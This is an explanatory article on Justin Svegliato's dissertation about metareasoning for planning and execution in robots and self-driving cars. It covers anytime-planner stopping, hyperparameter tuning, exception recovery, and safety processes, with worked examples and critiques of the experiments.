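# Justin Svegliato's Dissertation on Metareasoning for Planning and Execution in Autonomous Systems

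## What the dissertation argues and how it is organised

*Metareasoning for Planning and Execution in Autonomous Systems* is the doctoral dissertation that computer scientist Justin Svegliato wrote at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It is about metareasoning, the reasoning a system uses to monitor and control its own reasoning, in robots, self-driving cars and similar machines that have to act without a person directing each move. Svegliato defended the dissertation in October 2021 and appears to have received the degree early in 2022.

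Shlomo Zilberstein, who joined the university in 1993 and directs its Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab, supervised the work. His UMass Amherst staff page, *Shlomo Zilberstein*, describes a long line of research on how much an agent should deliberate before it acts. Svegliato came to the lab with degrees in computer science and philosophy from Marist College and two years' experience at Goldman Sachs. In *Programmed for Success*, a profile for Marist, Fishman (2018) quotes Svegliato's version of the lab's question: "When should a robot stop thinking and start making an actual decision?" The dissertation addresses both that question and what a robot should do when things go wrong after it has started to move.

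### The basic concepts

A delivery robot might have to carry a parcel from a mailroom to an office on the fourth floor of a large building. Planning is computing what to do, including which corridors and lift to take and when to recharge. Execution is carrying out the plan while the environment responds, in this case with people stepping in the way and doors closing.

Researchers commonly describe a planning problem of this kind as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states (where the robot is, whether it holds the parcel, how much charge it has), a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for taking that action there. The word "Markov" stands for the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the robot came to be there. A policy is a rule that gives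 the action to take in each state. An optimal policy always takes an action that attains the maximum in

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, V(s) is the total reward the robot can expect from state s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that a crowded corridor lets the robot through on half of its attempts and that each attempt costs a minute. The corridor then takes two minutes on average, and a policy that minimises expected time will prefer it to a detour that reliably takes three.

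Such models grow quickly with each added variable. With 200 locations, ten battery levels and a parcel that is either on board or not, the robot's MDP has 4,000 states. Also recording whether each of twelve doors is open multiplies this by 4,096, to more than 16 million. Most designers would leave the doors out. The policy then has no action for a closed door, and a robot that meets one faces what Svegliato calls an exception, a situation that the main decision model does not represent well enough to resolve.

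The robot's sensors can detect that the door is shut, but not whether it is locked. In such cases a system can maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over states it cannot observe directly, and update it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.3 probability that the door is locked, and an unlocked door would stay shut for the next ten seconds with probability 0.4. If nobody opens the door in that time, the probability that it is locked rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.52. Planning over beliefs takes more computation than planning over known states, but it lets the robot account for the value of actions like waiting or knocking, whose main benefit is information.

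A system can interrupt an anytime algorithm and still get a usable solution, which tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. Suppose the robot's route planner finds a 12-minute route after one second, a 10-minute route after five seconds and a route of 9 minutes 48 seconds after half a minute. If the robot stands still while it plans, the parcel arrives after 12:01, 10:05 or 10:18, so the robot should leave with the 10-minute route even though more planning would find a shorter one. The effect of waiting also depends on the setting. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a drone, which gravity and wind act on while it plans, so it must either use energy to hold its position or deal with having drifted.

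Planning the route belongs to the object level, which comprises the processes that choose actions in the world. Deciding when to interrupt the planner belongs to the meta level, which monitors and adjusts those processes. Cox and Raja's introduction to the field, *Metareasoning*, adds a ground level underneath, where movement and sensing take place. Their example of meta-level control is the same decision about whether to execute the current plan or deliberate further in the hope of a better one.

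### Where metareasoning comes from

The modern form of the idea dates from the late 1980s, when several researchers applied decision theory to computation. Horvitz (1990), in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, set out a model of rational action for systems with limited computing resources, in which metareasoning weighs the harm of delay against the benefit of a better result. Horvitz emphasised analyses fast enough to run in real time. Speed matters here because a controller that takes a minute to decide whether to plan for another ten seconds spends longer on the decision than on the extra planning.

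Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, working in the same years, gave the idea its most quoted formulation. They treated each computation as an action with a value of its own:

value of a computation = expected utility of the action chosen after it − expected utility of the action now preferred − cost of the time it takes.

A system should keep computing as long as some available computation has a positive value. A computation that cannot change which action the system takes has no value, however much it improves the system's estimates. For example, if every plausible route to the fourth floor begins with the same lift, the delivery robot gains nothing by comparing the routes before it gets in, provided that it can compare them during the ride.

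Zilberstein's contribution centred on anytime algorithms. A performance profile describes how the quality of such an algorithm's solution changes with time, and a meta-level controller can use the profile to decide when to stop. Zilberstein and Eric Hansen later treated monitoring an anytime algorithm as a sequential decision problem, with a penalty for each act of monitoring. On this approach, an agent can be rational without finding the optimal action, as long as it controls its own decision procedure optimally within its limits. Svegliato's dissertation adopts this standard and extends monitoring to processes that have little to do with computing time.

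### The argument

The papers behind the dissertation share a line of reasoning that comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. An autonomous system has limited computation, and it works with a limited model of its surroundings.
2. Its designers cannot foresee every circumstance that it will meet.
3. The system can observe its own planning and execution while they run, at an acceptable cost.
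4. It should therefore monitor those processes and adjust them.

Few people in the field would dispute that computation and models are limited. According to UMass Amherst's account of the lab's research, finding the optimal action is neither feasible nor desirable in most practical settings, so an agent has to approximate. In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues say that designers also simplify models deliberately, because a model without simplifying assumptions would take too much computation to solve or be too hard to design. Faster hardware allows larger models but doesn't remove the limit. In the delivery robot's model, for example, each additional door doubles the number of states.

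The claim about foresight follows partly from this, since a designer who leaves things out of a model accepts that the robot will encounter some of them. An obvious alternative to metareasoning is to make the people who deploy a robot responsible for using it only where its assumptions hold and for stepping in when they fail. Svegliato and coauthors considered this and granted that human judgement can improve performance, but they wanted to limit human involvement and give the system most of the responsibility. That is as much a preference about how to run robots as a finding. It is most persuasive for machines that operate far from help or in large numbers, and less so for one robot in a staffed building.

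Metareasoning is also limited by what designers can foresee. They must decide in advance what the system will monitor and how it may respond, and a designer who never thought of doors will not have written a procedure for opening them. The argument still holds in a more modest form, because designers can often anticipate a kind of trouble, such as a blocked route, even when they cannot list every occasion on which it will occur or build them all into the main model. Metareasoning lets them keep procedures for such trouble separate from the main model, for the system to use when needed.

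The argument then depends on how much computation metareasoning requires, and the evidence on this is mixed. Lin analysed metareasoning for MDPs in general and proved that it is at most polynomially harder than solving the MDP with an algorithm that ignores thinking time. That bound doesn't help when solving the MDP is already too slow for the robot, and Lin concluded that optimal metareasoning is impractical in the general case and turned to approximations. More restricted controllers do better. Svegliato (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, described one that predicts a planner's progress from the current run, without preparatory work, and that outperformed earlier techniques that needed a great deal of it. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, use more information, predicting the value of the current solution from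 the planner's internal state as well as the time already spent. So "acceptable cost" is best read as a claim about particular methods, and it has to be shown for each one.

Another gap in the argument is that being able to monitor a system, even if monitoring uses no resources, does not justify adjusting it unless the adjustments tend to help. A controller that interrupts a planner just before a large improvement leaves the robot worse off than having no controller. Whether the system should adjust therefore depends on how well the meta level predicts, which may well differ between a route planner, whose progress is fairly regular, and a blocked corridor, whose cause the system has to guess.

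### Chapters and papers

Svegliato summarises the dissertation as a range of metareasoning techniques that monitor and control the planning and execution processes that make up an agent. The title and the papers reflect the same division. Two of the problems concern planning, where the aim is efficiency, and two concern execution, where the aim is reliability. The links between papers and chapters are inferred from subjects and dates, more firmly in some cases than in others.

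On the planning side, the 2018 paper on online performance prediction deals with when to interrupt an anytime algorithm. A sequel, which the robotics conference ICRA accepted in January 2020, replaces the explicit predictions with reinforcement learning, using trial and error guided by reward to learn when to stop. *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning* (Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) deals with the related problem of how to tune the planner's settings while it runs. This paper may not correspond to a chapter in Svegliato's dissertation, because its first author, Abhinav Bhatia, later wrote a thesis under Zilberstein that covers the same subject. According to UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense* notice, that thesis's first contribution is the use of deep reinforcement learning to choose stopping points and settings jointly for anytime planners. Both dissertations could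 draw on the collaboration, but the paper alone does not establish that Svegliato's includes a chapter on it.

On the execution side, the 2019 exception-recovery paper describes a system that interleaves its main decision process with exception handlers and uses a belief to choose among them. A 2021 workshop paper and a 2022 ICRA paper address the remaining problem, safety. They introduce safety processes, each of which monitors one safety concern and recommends adjustments to the system's behaviour.

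Svegliato outlined the dissertation in a doctoral consortium paper that the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted in July 2020. The work on stopping and on exceptions had already appeared by then, but the papers on tuning and on safety reached workshops only in the spring and summer of 2021, a few months before the defence.

The extension to execution is the more unusual part. Metareasoning research had mostly treated computation time as the scarce resource, and the notice of Bhatia's defence describes even the recent learning-based work that way. Bhatia's thesis adds data and permissible risk to the resources that a meta level manages. Svegliato's title implies that metareasoning problems have something else in common, a running process that the system can monitor and correct, whichever resource is scarce.

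Ethics does not appear to be one of the dissertation's methods. Neither the title nor Svegliato's summary refers to it, although the text may mention it in passing. Svegliato did publish on ethics throughout the same period. A 2021 paper he wrote with Samer Nashed and Zilberstein, on systems that optimise a task while following an ethical framework, won a Distinguished Paper Award at the AAAI conference. The lab's publication list places that paper under "Human Compatible AI", and the paper's abstract describes a way for developers to implement ethical theories but does not mention metareasoning.

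## Efficiency: deciding how long and how to plan

The delivery robot that left with a 10-minute route, although more planning would have found a shorter one, was trading the quality of a plan against the time spent on it. To make that trade by calculation, it needs one scale for both. Researchers use a time-dependent utility function U(q, t), the value of having a solution of quality q at time t. They usually split it into two parts:

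U(q, t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t),

where U_I is what the solution would be worth if it arrived at once and U_C is the cost of the time. Quality normally runs from 0, for no solution, to 1, for an optimal one. If a route costs c and the best possible route costs c*, its quality is c*/c. Nobody knows c* in advance for a hard problem, so experimenters tend to put a lower bound in its place.

The stopping problem is to interrupt the planner when U is highest, without knowing how quality will develop. Take U = 100q − 5t and two invented runs of a planner:

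| Step | Steady run: quality | Utility | Stalled run: quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 45 | 0.50 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.52 | 42 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 65 | 0.53 | 38 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 64 | 0.80 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 61 | – | – |

In the steady run, the system should stop at step 3. A controller that looks only one step ahead, which the literature calls myopic, gets this right because each gain in quality is smaller than the one before, so once the next step isn't worth the extra time, no later step will be. In the stalled run, it stops at step 1 with a utility of 45 because step 2 would lower it to 42, and so it misses the 60 available at step 4. Stalls are common in practice. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that many algorithms have a setup phase without any improvement, and that a search that has exhausted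 one kind of change to a solution can start improving again when it switches to another.

Eric Hansen and Zilberstein gave the standard nonmyopic answer in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001). They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. Leaving out the charge for each act of monitoring, the value of holding a solution of quality q at step t is

V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, t) V(q′, t + 1) }.

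The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the expected value of continuing. Suppose the stalled run ends at step 4, and a planner with quality 0.53 at step 3 jumps to 0.80 with probability p and otherwise stays at 0.53. Continuing is then worth 60p + 33(1 − p) and stopping is worth 38, so the planner should continue if p is above about 0.19. At step 1, stopping is worth 45, so p must be above about 0.44 (treating the two small gains in between as certain).

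The probabilities come from a performance profile, which must be compiled before the system is deployed. This often requires running the planner to completion on more than a thousand problems, which can take days or weeks if the problems are complex. If the algorithm, the type of problem or the computer changes, the profile must be compiled again.

### Predicting performance during the run

The 2018 method that Svegliato developed with Kyle Wray and Zilberstein needs no profile. At fixed intervals, every tenth of a second in the experiments, the controller adds the quality of the current solution to a performance history. It then fits a curve to that history by least squares,

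f(x) = θ₁ g(x + θ₂) + θ₃,

where g is a function that flattens out, such as the arctangent or the logarithm. The curve gives a projected quality p for each remaining step up to a time limit. Finally the controller checks one of two stopping conditions. The myopic condition lets the planner continue while

U(p at the next step, t + Δt) − U(q, t) > 0,

and the nonmyopic condition while

max over later times t′ of U(p at t′, t′) − U(q, t) > 0.

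The nonmyopic condition can keep a planner running through a flat stretch if the projected quality rises later. But the projection only extends the trend already observed. A logarithmic curve fitted to the first three qualities of the stalled run predicts about 0.54 for the fourth, so a controller that reached step 3 would stop there under either condition.

The experiments compared the myopic and nonmyopic versions of the new controller with Hansen and Zilberstein's profile-based equivalents, on 50 instances of each problem. Planner and controller ran as parallel processes, and utility took the form αq − e^(βt), with α and β chosen so that the best stopping point was neither immediate nor at the end. One test used the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, which shortens a travelling salesman's tour by rearranging parts of it. With 50 to 90 cities, the new nonmyopic controller fell short of the best achievable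 utility by 1.1 to 1.6%, and the profile-based one by 1.8 to 3.7%. The myopic controllers, which look only one step ahead, did far worse, with losses of 14 to 37% for the new controller and 34 to 57% for the profile-based one.

The new controller also did better on a scheduling problem and an assignment problem. In job-shop scheduling, where a genetic algorithm assigns tasks to machines, its nonmyopic utility was 119.2 against 115.6 with 20 jobs, and 102.6 against 95.6 with 40 jobs. When simulated annealing was used to assign 100 facilities to locations, its nonmyopic utility was 165.6 against 162.8.

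The largest differences came from a simulated mobile robot whose planner gradually reduces the chance of hitting an obstacle. The new nonmyopic controller scored 88.4 on an office map, compared with 79.1 for the old one, and 87.9 and 86.7 on two maps of coal mines, compared with 56.0 and 70.8. Svegliato and his coauthors also ran their controller on a physical robot, but without a baseline. The robot drove between boxes to reach the goal when the penalty for time was high, and went around them when it was low.

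A fitted curve can beat a method that earlier work had shown to be optimal because that method is optimal only if its profile is exact. A real profile averages over many problems, sorts quality and time into coarse bins, and reflects the load on the processor when it was compiled. An average helps least when progress varies widely from one instance to the next, as it did with the robot's planner.

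### Learning when to stop

A second way to avoid the profile is to let the controller learn from experience. Svegliato and Zilberstein tried this on a single benchmark in *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents*, a 2018 workshop paper. They used temporal difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the one that follows it. A 2020 ICRA paper covers the approach more fully, and its preprint is *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Planning*, by Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein.

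They set up the stopping problem as an MDP. A state is a pair (q, t), the actions are to stop or to continue, and the reward for continuing is the change in utility, U(q′, t′) − U(q, t). Stopping earns nothing. In the steady run the rewards are 45, 15, 5, −1 and −3, and a controller that stops after the third has collected 65, exactly the utility of the solution it holds. "Model-free" means that the controller never estimates the transition probabilities. In the version that uses Q-learning, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from action a in state s, and after each step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed:

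Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

It mostly takes the action with the higher estimate, and occasionally a random one so that it goes on exploring.

Svegliato and colleagues prove that the best policy for this MDP stops the planner optimally if the next quality depends only on the current quality and time. This condition is strong: the steady and stalled runs both have quality 0.50 after one step, so a controller that observes only (q, t) has to treat them alike, however else the two problems differ. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest adding features of the algorithm or the problem to the state.

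The experiments used two learning rules, Q-learning and the related SARSA, and stored the estimates either in a table with a separate entry for each state or as a weighted sum of smooth waves (a Fourier basis). Each learner trained on 5,000 random problems. The baseline was Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic programming with a profile from 2,000 problems. The percentages below are average utility losses over 100 test problems for each size or map, with the lowest and highest figures given for each group.

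| Problem | Profile and dynamic programming | Learning with a table | Learning with a Fourier basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, 40–90 cities | 9.0–15.3 | 8.6–26.4 | 2.3–6.8 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 2.5–5.5 | 14.4–18.3 | 1.4–2.8 |
| Quadratic assignment | 4.3–7.1 | 3.4–4.4 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Simulated robot, three maps | 10.6–12.0 | 3.6–6.7 | 2.3–3.4 |

Only the Fourier versions beat the planning baseline in every domain, although the paper states this of its approach as a whole. The tabular versions did worse than the baseline on every job-shop problem and in 11 of 12 comparisons on the travelling salesman problem. Updating a table's entry for one state doesn't change the entries for neighbouring states, and 5,000 problems were probably too few to fill the table.

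The results also don't establish that learning improves on the 2018 curve-fitting method, which was not among the baselines. That method lost at most 1.6% on problems with 50 to 90 cities, but the figures are hard to compare because the profile-based baseline loses 1.8 to 3.7% in one paper and 9.0 to 15.3% in the other. Learning also brings back some of the preparation that the 2018 method had removed, but it lets the controller keep learning when conditions change. After a change in the number of cities, the Fourier learners adapted within 1,000 problems.

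### Tuning the planner as it runs

A planner usually has settings, or hyperparameters, that affect how fast it finds a first solution and how good its later ones are. Bhatia and colleagues had the meta level decide not only when to stop the planner but also which settings it should use while it runs.

Their main example is anytime weighted A*, a search algorithm that builds paths outwards from a start. At each point it extends the path whose end node n has the lowest value of

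f(n) = g(n) + w · h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of reaching n, h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost and w is a weight of at least 1. Suppose that one node has g = 4 and h = 6 and another has g = 7 and h = 4. With w = 1 the scores are 10 and 11, and the search extends the first. With w = 3 they are 22 and 19, and it extends the second, which looks closer to the goal. A high weight therefore tends to produce some solution quickly, and a low one tends to produce better solutions later.

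The meta-level MDP keeps the same reward, the change in utility at each step. Its state adds to quality and time a description of the search:

- the current weight;
- statistics of g and h over the nodes waiting for extension, and the number of those nodes;
- characteristics of the problem, such as the number of cities;
- the load on the processor.

An action either stops the search or continues it and moves the weight one place up or down the list 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5. There are far too many states for a table, so a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units estimates the action values. It was trained on 15,000 generated problems using deep Q-learning, a form of deep reinforcement learning.

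The tests covered 1,000 new instances each of a 15-tile sliding puzzle, a variant in which moving tile i costs 1/i, a travelling salesman problem with 25 to 35 cities, and navigation on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. The utility function subtracted 0.25 for using all the time up to the deadline, on a scale where an optimal solution is worth 1. The baselines were the six fixed weights and a schedule that lowers the weight after each solution, all of which ran until the deadline.

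When the controller could change the weight but not stop early, its mean utility was higher than the best baseline's on the two puzzles and about the same on the other two problems. When it could also stop early, it did better than the best baseline on all four. The first comparison is the fairer test of tuning, because in the second the baselines could not stop early and so incurred the full time penalty. Combining a fixed weight with one of the earlier stopping methods might have narrowed the gap. Still, the best baseline differed between problems (the falling schedule on two, a weight of 4 on one and a weight of 5 on another), while the controller did not require anyone to choose a weight or schedule by hand.

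The 2022 paper also does not compare its method with adjusting the weight of anytime weighted A* at random, which takes no training. It cites a 2021 paper by Bhatia, Svegliato and Zilberstein on the benefits of random adjustment. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning when to change the weight and how much from changing it at all.

The second application was RRT*, which plans a robot's motion by growing a tree of randomly sampled positions through free space. The controller adjusted how far the tree grows with each sample and which part of the map the samples come from. After 1,000 samples, the mean quality was about 0.73, compared with 0.62 for standard RRT* with a large growth setting and 0.59 with a small one. This test had no penalty for using time before the deadline, so it measures tuning alone. Bhatia and colleagues kept the network's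 design but had to choose new features and train it on 30,000 problems.

### What the monitoring costs

The dissertation's argument requires that a system can observe its own planning with acceptable overhead, and the reported overhead for these methods is low. Changing the weight of A* during a search requires keeping the waiting nodes in six different orders, which Bhatia and colleagues found added less than 1% overhead. Training took a few hours per problem, before the system went into use. The 2018 controller only has to fit a three-parameter curve ten times a second, but it did this in a separate process. On a robot with a single busy processor, the fitting would take time from the planner.

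The theoretical results look more discouraging. Conitzer and Sandholm examined three metareasoning problems and showed that each is at least NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. One is how to divide time between planners that work on different problems. For example, a newspaper has three fleets of delivery trucks and a few hours to improve their routes. With five hours, the best plan splits the time between the first two fleets and saves 2.5 units, but with six, the best plan spends all the time on the third and saves 4. The problem is hard even when the company knows exactly how much each hour will save, because a planner that saves nothing until it has run for c hours and then saves v is equivalent to an item of weight c and value v in the classic problem of packing a knapsack. If returns always diminish, a polynomial-time algorithm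 exists.

The other two problems are choosing which of several possible actions to evaluate and choosing which tests to run to identify the state of the world. Choosing tests is PSPACE-hard in general, and PSPACE-hard problems are believed to be even harder.

These hardness results don't rule out the methods above, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. Deciding when to stop one planner on one problem is a much smaller task. With 100 levels of quality and 20 time steps, there are 2,000 states, which dynamic programming handles easily. The hardness results apply when a robot has to divide its time among several planners or several ways of investigating what has gone wrong. In those cases, a designer has to settle for approximations.

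A more practical objection is that every method so far assumes the quality q is known. This is reasonable for a tour, because the system can add up its length, but less so for an MDP, where the value of a half-finished policy depends on everything that might happen while the robot follows it. Budd and colleagues (2024) found that evaluating the current policy at every step increased computation by 50 to 100%, and that a controller that did this learned to stop almost immediately. Using the midpoint between the planner's upper and lower bounds as an estimate took little computation but was too inaccurate to work well.

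Their controller receives features of the planner and the problem and learns from the cost of the policy it finally executes. It had significantly lower total costs than either alternative over 1,000 unseen problems in each of two simulated domains, a treasure hunt and a race track. On the race track, it did about as well without the features that describe the planner's internal state, so more monitoring does not always help.

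### Planning before acting and planning on the way

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) make a broader criticism in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*. They say that most metareasoning methods control only how long an agent thinks before it executes its best solution. This applies to all of Svegliato's planning papers described here. In each, the planner runs, the controller stops it and the robot sets off. A robot that can also plan on the way has more choices. If its route may lead through a door it cannot open, it can go and look at the door before working out what lies behind it. If it has to cross a radioactive area, it can do its planning where the radiation is low.

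At each step, their controller either runs the planner a little longer, with settings it selects, or takes one action from the current policy. They trained it on 10,000 problems in each of two domains and tested it on 1,000 more. The baselines were a fixed ratio of planning to acting, Lin's myopic controller, and their own 2024 method, which plans only at the start. All comparisons use excess cost, the amount above what an optimal policy would cost if planning added no cost.

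In a race whose finish line might be blocked, the excess cost was 37% higher with Lin's controller than with the new one, 30% higher with the 2024 method, and 51% higher with the best fixed ratio. In the radioactive area, Lin's controller had 2.4 times the new controller's excess cost, and the 2024 method had 2.9 times. Removing the new controller's ability to tune the planner made little difference in the radioactive area, where most of the benefit came from choosing when and where to plan, but made the results 18% worse in the race.

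Budd and colleagues designed both domains to bring out the advantages of planning on the way, so the margins are weak evidence of how much a robot would gain in an ordinary building, where the penalty for planning is much the same in every corridor. Their controller also needs a representative set of problems to train on, and it can't send the robot somewhere merely because the penalty for planning is lower there. Like most work on metareasoning for planning, including that of Bhatia and colleagues, their method assumes that the planner's model of the world is accurate.

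## Safety: recovering from exceptions and limiting danger during execution

The dissertation's work on execution starts with situations that the planner's model of the world leaves out. An exception, such as the closed door missing from the delivery robot's model, stops the task, but a safety concern can arise while the task is going well. For example, the robot may be on schedule and heading to the right office when its wheels start to slip on the freshly mopped fourth-floor corridor, with people nearby. It should slow down, even though the task itself gives it no reason to.

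Recovering from exceptions and limiting danger require different designs. The system handles an exception by suspending its main decision process and running another in its place, but when it detects a danger, it should usually continue the task and adjust how it does so.

### Passing control to an exception handler

In the 2019 design by Svegliato and colleagues, each exception handler has its own decision model for one kind of exception. A controller above the handlers and the main decision process maintains a belief about which exception, if any, is present. Control passes between them in a cycle:

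1. The controller selects a process according to its current belief and hands over control.
2. The main decision process runs for a fixed period, whereas a handler runs until it terminates itself.
3. The process returns control along with an indicator, a signal about how things went. The main process might report that the route is complete or that something is in the way, and a handler that the obstacle has gone or is still there.
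4. The controller updates its belief and selects again.

The controller is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP a set of observations and the probability O(a, s′, ω) of observing ω after action a leads to state s′. Each state combines an ordinary state with an exception, where "no exception" is one of the options. The actions include whole decision processes as well as simple steps such as waiting. After each action and observation, the new belief is

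b′(s′) = η O(a, s′, ω) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where η scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In an invented example, an exception has a prior probability of 0.05, and a warning signal occurs with probability 0.9 if the exception is present and 0.1 if it is not. One signal raises the belief that the exception is present to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. A second, independent signal raises it to about 0.81. If the second reading gives no warning, the belief falls back to 0.05.

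What the controller should do at each of these beliefs depends on the costs. Suppose that carrying on costs 100 if there is an exception and nothing otherwise, that running the handler costs 10 if there is an exception and 40 if there isn't, and that waiting for another reading costs 5. The expected costs, assuming the best choice after any wait, are:

| Belief in an exception | Carry on | Run the handler | Wait for another reading |
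|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 38.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.32 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| 0.81 | 81.0 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

The controller continues at a belief of 0.05, waits at 0.32 and runs the handler at 0.81. The costs determine which action is best for each range of beliefs. Running the handler at the first signal would cost more than twice as much as waiting. However, the calculation assumes that the signals are independent. If the same dirty camera lens causes both, the second adds no evidence, and the controller will run the handler at a belief of 0.81 when the evidence supports only 0.32.

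The controller uses four summaries, or profiles, of each process: the state in which the process is likely to leave the system, the exceptions likely to be present afterwards, the expected cost and the likely indicators. It does not need a model of how a handler works, which greatly reduces computation. In the paper's driving example, a single model covering 30 intersections and three obstacle problems of 40 states each would have 30 × 40³ states, or 1.92 million, which Svegliato and colleagues say the best POMDP solvers could not handle. The controller has 16 states instead, which combine four waiting times with four possibilities for the exception.

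However, someone has to supply the profiles, and the controller's choices are only as good as those estimates. Svegliato's 2018 stopping method was designed to avoid similar preparatory work. The small state space also allows only one exception at a time, so the model cannot represent a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry as two exceptions. Svegliato and colleagues left simultaneous, interacting exceptions for future work.

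### The driving experiments

In the driving application, the main decision process finds a route assuming there are no obstacles. Separate handlers deal with static obstacles, which stay where they are; dynamic obstacles, which stop and go; and erratic obstacles, which behave unpredictably. All three handlers use the same model, whose 40 states represent the car's position relative to the obstacle, whether the left and right lanes are open, and whether the obstacle is blocking the way. The handlers differ only in how likely the obstacle is to start or stop blocking the way. The best policy is to pass at once when this probability is low, pass with caution when it is medium, and wait when it is high.

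A fourth handler transfers control to the human driver. The simulated route had three obstacles of each kind, plus three unrecognised ones that only the driver could deal with. Svegliato and colleagues added the handlers one at a time:

| Handlers available | Incidents | Time driven autonomously | Transfers to the driver | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
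| Driver, static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic, erratic | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

An incident here is a collision or an endless wait that would prevent the car from finishing the route.

Each new handler saves about 50 seconds, or nearly 17 seconds per obstacle, regardless of the type of obstacle. According to the paper, a safe transfer of control takes 8 seconds, so the saving per obstacle is close to the 16 seconds needed to hand control to the driver and back. The handlers therefore save time almost entirely by avoiding these transfers, rather than by getting past obstacles faster than a person does.

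The drop from 12 incidents to none is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison car has no way to deal with obstacles and the design assumes that the driver can handle any obstacle. The number of transfers also exactly matches the number of obstacles without an automated handler, so nothing suggests that the car ever misidentified an obstacle, which is the problem the belief is meant to manage. A more informative test would have included a second car with the same handlers and a simple rule for choosing between them, such as running the handler for whatever the sensors last reported. Without that comparison, the results show that handlers are useful but not how much the belief adds.

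Svegliato and colleagues also ran the full system on a prototype car on a real road, where it encountered a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. They report that the system was effective but give no figures. A demonstration like this shows that the software can work with real sensors at driving speed, which a simulation cannot show. It provides little evidence about reliability, because three successes in three independent encounters would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level.

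The paper also offers a proof that the car is "robust", meaning that each exception on its list has a handler guaranteed to resolve it. The argument is that a car can always avoid a collision by stopping, and can proceed once the obstacle no longer blocks the way. This holds in the model because even a static obstacle has a low probability of ceasing to block. But the wait could last all night if a parked vehicle blocks a street with no open lane.

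### Safety processes that run beside the task

*Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Svegliato, Connor Basich, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, addresses dangers that arise while the task continues. According to the abstract in UMass Amherst's *Research*, a task process runs in parallel with safety processes, one for each safety concern. A recommendation algorithm generates each safety process's recommendations, and a conflict resolver arbitrates when they conflict.

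The system aims to keep both the severity of safety concerns and the interference with the task low. It needs both aims because a rover could limit severity by never leaving its landing site, or avoid interference by ignoring every warning that would slow it down. Saisubramanian (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*, summarises the aim as detecting safety violations and recovering quickly with as little interference as possible.

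Recommendations can conflict even when every process is right about its own concern. Suppose a rover is crossing rough ground as a dust storm approaches. One safety process watches the ground and another the storm, and each rates three speeds on an invented scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (loss of the rover):

| Speed | Severity: ground | Severity: storm | Interference with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
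| Slower | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Unchanged | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Faster | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The ground process recommends slowing down and the storm process recommends speeding up. A resolver that minimises the worst severity would leave the speed unchanged, which neither process recommended. It can choose this option only if it receives ratings for all three speeds, not just each process's favourite. A resolver that adds up the severities would slow down, with a total of 5 against 6 for each of the other two options. It would therefore score speeding up, which may destroy the rover, the same as leaving the speed unchanged. For dangers this serious, it is safer to rule out the worst outcomes first and use interference only to choose among the remaining options.

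Work from the same lab on negative side effects, the unintended harm that a system does while completing its task, reverses these priorities. In a 2022 paper, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Ece Kamar put the task first but let the system give up a limited amount of performance, called slack, to reduce side effects. With 10% slack, a delivery robot with a 10-minute route could take up to 11 minutes to avoid scuffing a new floor. Putting the task first suits minor damage. In a survey of 183 people about robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, Saisubramanian, Shannon Roberts and Zilberstein found that users would tolerate side effects that were not critical to safety.

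Running the processes in parallel also relaxes a limit of the 2019 design, since several concerns can be active at once. However, separate processes can still miss a danger that comes from a combination of conditions. For example, a rover may be safe on a slope at normal speed and safe on level ground with a low battery, but it could run out of power halfway up the slope if its battery is low. Unless one process represents both the slope and the battery, no rating will reflect this danger, so the resolver cannot account for it.

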